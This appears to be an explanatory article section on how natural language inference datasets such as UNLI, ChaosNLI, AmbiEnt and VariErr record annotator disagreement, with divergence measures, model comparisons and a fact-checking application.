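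### One probability for each pair

Another option is to replace the three labels with a number. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, asked crowd workers how likely each hypothesis was, given the premise. Their dataset, UNLI, covers 61,597 pairs from SNLI. Workers saw five pairs at a time and set a slider for each. The researchers stretched the scale near 0 and 1, because people care more about the difference between impossible and 1 percent than between 50 and 51 percent. Each pair's score is the average of two or three workers' ratings.

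The scores separate hypotheses that share a label. SNLI pairs the premise "A man is singing into a microphone" with these five, all labelled neutral:

| Hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

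A search engine could use these differences, which the neutral label hides, to rank documents. UNLI's approach is also close to Glickman and Dagan's original definition, which used the probability of the hypothesis given the text as a measure of confidence. UNLI's raters estimate that probability directly.

The ratings contain information that a program can't easily get from the labels. Chen and colleagues first trained BERT on roughly 500,000 SNLI pairs, with each label replaced by its average rating (0.93 for entailment, 0.43 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction). BERT's predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with people's ratings on the development set. Training on 55,517 rated pairs instead raised this to 0.64, and training on both sets raised it to 0.68. For comparison, the averages from a new round of human ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the original averages.

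BERT was therefore nearly as good as people by this measure, but it made some bad mistakes. When a race car "sits in the pits," it put the probability that the car was going fast at 72 percent, while people put it at practically zero. A version that saw only the hypotheses reached a correlation of 0.38, so some of SNLI's annotation artifacts carried over to UNLI.

An average can't show whether people disagree. The score is 0.5 when two raters both answer 50 percent, and also when one answers 0 and the other 100, even though the first two are unsure and the other two are certain of opposite things. Chen and colleagues say they wanted to measure uncertainty about the inference, which they distinguish from disagreement between people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski make the same distinction. They accept that an average can represent opinions spread around one value, with some loss of detail, but argue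 that it fails when opinions form separate groups.

### Keeping the whole distribution

A label distribution shows how annotators split on a pair. Researchers collect many votes on each pair and compute the share for each label, which a program then has to predict. They also need a measure of how far the prediction is from the human votes.

Let $p$ be the annotators' shares and $q$ the program's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

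$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the program gives less probability to labels that people choose. If the program gives no probability at all to a label that somebody chose, the divergence is infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $m = \frac{1}{2}(p + q)$:

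$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits and lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose 60 percent of annotators choose entailment and 40 percent choose neutral, and a program is certain of entailment. The average distribution is 80 percent entailment and 20 percent neutral, so

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = 0.6 \log_2 \frac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.15$$

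$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m) = 1 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{0.8} \approx 0.32$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is half the sum, or about 0.24 bits. By the usual measure the program's answer is simply correct, because entailment is the majority label. Other predictions for the same pair show how far the two measures can differ:

| Program's prediction (entailment / neutral) | Matches majority label | Divergence |
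|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | yes | 0.24 bits |
| 60 / 40 | yes | 0 |
| 40 / 60 | no | 0.03 bits |

The program in the last row gets no credit for accuracy, but it estimates human opinion much more closely than the program that is certain.

Estimating the distribution of labels for a pair takes many votes. If 60 percent of a population would choose entailment, the share who choose it in a sample of five people will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and in a sample of 100 by about five. Nie and colleagues paid up to 50 cents for ten judgments. At that rate, a hundred votes on each pair would cost up to $50,000 for a test set of 10,000 pairs and about $2.8 million for SNLI's training set. Bowman and Dahl assume at least 45 seconds per judgment and pay of $15 an hour, which would make each vote nearly four times as expensive.

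Researchers could save most of this money by collecting extra votes only where the first few disagree, because a single label loses fairly little where they all match. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues gathered 50 votes each on 100 SNLI pairs whose original five votes had been unanimous. The entropy of the new votes, which is 0 when everyone agrees, averaged 0.31 bits, about the same as a split of 94 to 6. For ChaosNLI's disputed SNLI pairs, it averaged 0.80 bits, or about 76 to 24.

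Even an accurate distribution doesn't show why people voted as they did. Hong and colleagues compared annotators' explanations in LiveNLI and found that any two were of the same kind 60 percent of the time when four annotators had split evenly between two labels, and 62 percent of the time when they were unanimous. The gap was wider in VariErr, with 56 percent for split pairs and 76 percent for unanimous ones. A divided vote can therefore exaggerate how differently people understood the sentences.

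### Several labels, or several readings

If two labels are defensible, a dataset can list both. Kalouli and colleagues did this in their corrected version of SICK, with one label for strict logic and one for common sense. Jiang and de Marneffe instead accepted any label with at least 20 percent of the votes. This is easier than estimating exact shares, but the threshold is arbitrary. A pair whose votes split 81 to 19 gets one label, while pairs that split 79 to 21 and 50 to 50 both get two. If a program may give any accepted label, it can pass without detecting that the pair is ambiguous, so a test for detecting ambiguity has to require the exact set.

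A set of labels doesn't show which reading of the sentences makes each label right. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included some of WANLI's creators, therefore introduced AmbiEnt, a dataset that includes the readings. About 35 percent of its 1,645 pairs have more than one label. For each label of an ambiguous pair, the dataset gives a rewritten sentence that allows only the matching reading. The researchers collected or wrote 142 of the pairs themselves. A language model generated the rest, 37 linguistics students labelled and rewrote them, and members of the team checked the results.

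In one pair, the premise is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and the hypothesis is that the cat was not hit. "I'm afraid" can express worry or introduce bad news. Of nine crowd workers who had to pick a single label, seven chose neutral and two chose contradiction. All nine chose neutral when the premise began "I'm worried" instead, and all nine chose contradiction when it began "I'm sorry to share that."

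The ambiguous pairs generally followed this pattern, with agreement (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.12 on the original sentences and 0.67 on the rewritten ones. Workers also recognized 97 percent of the intended readings as possible meanings, but they accepted 47 percent of the decoys too, which were imperfect paraphrases made by translating each sentence into Yoruba and back. Liu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent disagreement between people comes from ambiguity that each person can recognize.

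That conclusion applies to pairs chosen for being ambiguous and may not extend to most disputes in MultiNLI. The most common cause of disagreement that Jiang and de Marneffe found there was an inference that is probable but not certain. For example, when Sir James nods at an admission that something is absurd, the sentence is clear, but readers differ over what the nod shows. Rewriting it as "Sir James nods in agreement" would add a fact that the original leaves open.

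Liu and colleagues saw language models take this shortcut. One sentence, which says that a man always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams, can mean either that she advises him to follow them or that he ignores her in order to follow them. ChatGPT repeated the sentence without clarifying it and added that he therefore does, or doesn't, follow his dreams. Workers sometimes accepted such answers because the added conclusion did force the right label.

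Even so, crowd workers approved only 32 percent of the rewrites and labels from GPT-4, the best model in that 2023 test, compared with 90 percent of those in the dataset. GPT-4 also gave contradictory answers for 76 percent of the pairs of readings: that a sentence might mean either one, that it could *only* mean the first, and that it could *only* mean the second.

The researchers then tested whether smaller models could predict AmbiEnt's exact sets of labels:

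| What the model was trained to predict | Exact set correct |
|---|---|
| one probability (UNLI) | 24.5% |
| a distribution (SNLI and MultiNLI votes) | 21.0% |
| a distribution (estimates from another model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI) | 24.3% |
| a set of labels (MultiNLI votes) | 15.8% |
| a set of labels (two models trained on WANLI) | 35.1% and 43.6% |

Random guessing would score 14 percent. The WANLI models did best, but they had an advantage because Liu and colleagues had generated most of AmbiEnt by imitating WANLI pairs and had used a model trained on WANLI to choose which new pairs to keep. The weak result for the other model trained on sets suggests that the training data mattered at least as much as the form of the answer.

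Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, propose a system that would detect whether a sentence pair is ambiguous, identify the type of ambiguity, rewrite the sentence for each reading, and then label each version. For example, "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary," but not if Mary is a celebrity he admires from a distance. They argue that predicting annotators' votes shows only that people disagree, and that this system would also explain why they do.

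This is a position paper, and the authors haven't tested the system. They know of no dataset that marks types of ambiguity and no program that identifies them. They also acknowledge that there is no established method for separating ambiguity from vague guidelines or annotators' habits. Their first stage therefore depends on an unsolved problem. They count merely probable inferences as a type of ambiguity too, but for pairs like the one about Sir James, the third stage would then have only one reading to write down.

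### Two purposes for annotation

The main evidence for keeping disagreement is that it is reproducible. When Nie and colleagues collected a hundred votes per pair from a second group, the votes split in nearly the same proportions as the first group's. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski add that an inference program is often one part of a larger system, and they want it to pass on its uncertainty so that later parts "can decide if and how to handle" disputed inferences. If a dataset contains only the majority label, nobody who uses it can recover the split. According to Madaan and colleagues, the computational linguist Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that the field could benefit from embracing disagreement instead of resolving it.

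There is also some evidence that disagreement helps in training. Jayaweera and Dorr cite a 2021 study by Meissner and colleagues in which models trained on the share of votes each label received came closer to human judgments and predicted single labels more accurately.

Disagreement can be reproducible and still not be worth keeping. If the instructions don't say whether two sentences describe the same event, a second group of annotators will be divided for the same reason as the first. Better instructions could remove the split, and a program that learned to predict it would have learned the effect of unclear wording. Even Jayaweera and Dorr, who want systems to represent several readings, say that clearer instructions can usually resolve such cases. A distribution of labels also mixes mistakes with real differences of opinion. VariErr's annotators rejected 15 percent of their own labels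 on a second look, and an ordinary vote would have counted all of them.

Each side may be right for a different purpose. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation encourages annotators to give their own views, so the dataset records what they believe. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a single view set out in the guidelines, so that a program can learn to apply it to new texts. Röttger and colleagues advise dataset makers to choose one explicitly, based on the data's intended use, and to document the choice.

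They developed the distinction for subjective tasks, commonly hate speech detection. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) says that a designer of a content moderation system would choose the prescriptive approach. A website that removes posts needs one rule for everyone, while a sociologist who studies what people find hateful needs their differing opinions.

The distinction also fits textual entailment well. FraCaS was prescriptive, and the PASCAL challenges largely were too, since their annotators had instructions to ignore tense and accept very probable inferences. Disagreement in such a dataset usually means that an annotator made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, and the organizers can correct either. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) argues for recording which guideline applies to each item, because this information is otherwise lost. Zaenen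 and colleagues had already made a similar request, asking test makers to state what kind of inference each item requires.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's ratings and ChaosNLI are meant to describe how people judge entailment, so discarding minority answers would defeat their purpose.

SNLI and MultiNLI are harder to classify. Their workers had a few lines of instructions and relied largely on their own judgment, as in a descriptive survey. But the majority's answer counts as correct, as if the workers had been applying a shared rule. This works for the many pairs that nearly everyone agrees on. For the Liddy pair, it gives a label that neither follows from a written rule nor matches what most people think.

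### How well models predict the split

Neural networks for this task came to output a probability for each label, using a final step called a softmax that turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It seemed possible that these probabilities already captured human disagreement, so that an output of 60 percent entailment and 40 percent neutral predicted a divided vote.

In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski trained BERT on each of their five datasets to test whether its probabilities would match the spread of people's answers. To keep the comparison fair, they used only the 289 pairs on which BERT's first choice matched both the original label and the new majority. The gap between its probabilities and people's answers was 0.37, whereas chance variation alone would give 0.03. The probabilities depended mostly on the dataset and had little to do with whether people disagreed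 about a particular pair. BERT nearly always spread them over several labels on RTE-2 and typically put them on one label in SNLI.

A year later, Nie and colleagues compared nine networks with ChaosNLI's votes. They reported the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, on which the certain program in the 60/40 example would score 0.49:

| Prediction | SNLI pairs | MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
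| another hundred people | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| best network | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| one third for each label | 0.38 | 0.30 |

On the MultiNLI pairs, no network came closer to the human votes than a guess that gave all three labels equal probability. The most accurate network, the large version of RoBERTa, was slightly further from the votes there than the smaller version. The networks had been trained on one label per pair, so their training had not rewarded them for predicting a split.

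Madaan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with their six Llama and Mistral models. All six were closer to the human votes than BERT or an even split, and larger models were closer than smaller ones. When the researchers trained two models from scratch, the divergence fell steadily during training. But all the models were much further from the human votes than a second group of people was.

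The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, matched the original label on 64 percent of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs and the new majority label on 70 percent. It chose entailment for the Liddy pair, which is wrong by MultiNLI's label.

Predicting the answers of particular people is a different task. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning With Disagreements competition, which included this task. Fifteen teams entered, and one of the four datasets was VariErr, which has 500 pairs and four annotators. Systems predicted the distribution of labels in one task and the labels each annotator had chosen in the other.

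The organizers replaced cross-entropy, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because earlier work had shown that it behaves in counterintuitive ways. For VariErr's distributions, they used a version of the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. They adapted it to allow for annotators who chose several labels. In both tasks, 0 is a perfect score:

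| System | Approach | Distance from distribution | Error on individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| twinhter | BERT-based model trained on each annotator's answers | 0.233 | 0.124 |
| Uncertain Mis(Takes) | measures how much 128 generated explanations differ | 0.308 | – |
| DeMeVa | language model shown examples of each annotator's answers | 0.382 | 0.228 |
| Opt-ICL | language model further trained on over 40 datasets with disagreement | 0.449 | 0.270 |
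| baseline | always predicts the most frequent answer | 0.595 | 0.345 |

The first two systems were statistically tied on distributions. Opt-ICL won the competition overall, but a much smaller model did better on this small dataset. twinhter, DeMeVa and Opt-ICL predicted each annotator's answer first, then derived the distribution from those predictions. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that adding up such individual predictions gives competitive results.

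These systems clearly learned something about how the four annotators answer, but it is less clear that they could predict disagreement among readers in general. Leonardelli and colleagues note that every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The share of four people who choose a label is also a very rough estimate of the share in a larger population. twinhter, DeMeVa and Opt-ICL also used the annotators' written explanations. If any of those explanations were for the test pairs, they would have nearly revealed the labels.

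ChaosNLI is still used for this kind of work. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper on handling ambiguous labels when aligning language models, uses the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI.

### Checking claims against sources

The choice between discarding, averaging and keeping disagreement matters in practice for fact-checking systems, which often use an inference model to decide whether evidence (the premise) supports a claim (the hypothesis).

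A news organization that checks its own articles needs a prescriptive standard. Suppose a source reports a medical association's warning that mental health problems are increasing, and an article states the increase as a fact. Most readers might accept this inference, but an editor could reasonably insist on attributing the claim to the association. A model that predicts readers' votes can't enforce that rule, however accurate it is. Enforcing it requires examples that annotators labelled under the rule.

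Someone who wants to know whether a sentence will mislead people needs descriptive data. If 60 percent of readers understand a sentence correctly and 40 percent draw a false conclusion from it, the majority label hides a problem that the distribution of labels would show. To fix the sentence, an editor also has to know how the 40 percent read it.

Liu and colleagues tried to find such sentences among 200 political claims that the website PolitiFact had checked. A language model paraphrased each claim five times, and an inference model trained on WANLI compared every paraphrase with the original. If the inference model gave any pair more than one label, the system flagged the claim as ambiguous, and the paraphrase in that pair suggested where the ambiguity was. One flagged claim was "When President Obama was elected, the market crashed." PolitiFact had rated it "barely true," and its fact-checker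 had noted that it could be taken to mean the election caused the crash.

The method found 89 percent of the claims in which fact-checkers had mentioned an ambiguity, but only 12 percent of the claims it flagged were among these. Some of the others were also useful, because the fact-checkers hadn't been looking for every ambiguity. For example, they hadn't mentioned that "on his very first day in office", in a claim about what Donald Trump said, could date either his statement or the policy he was promising.
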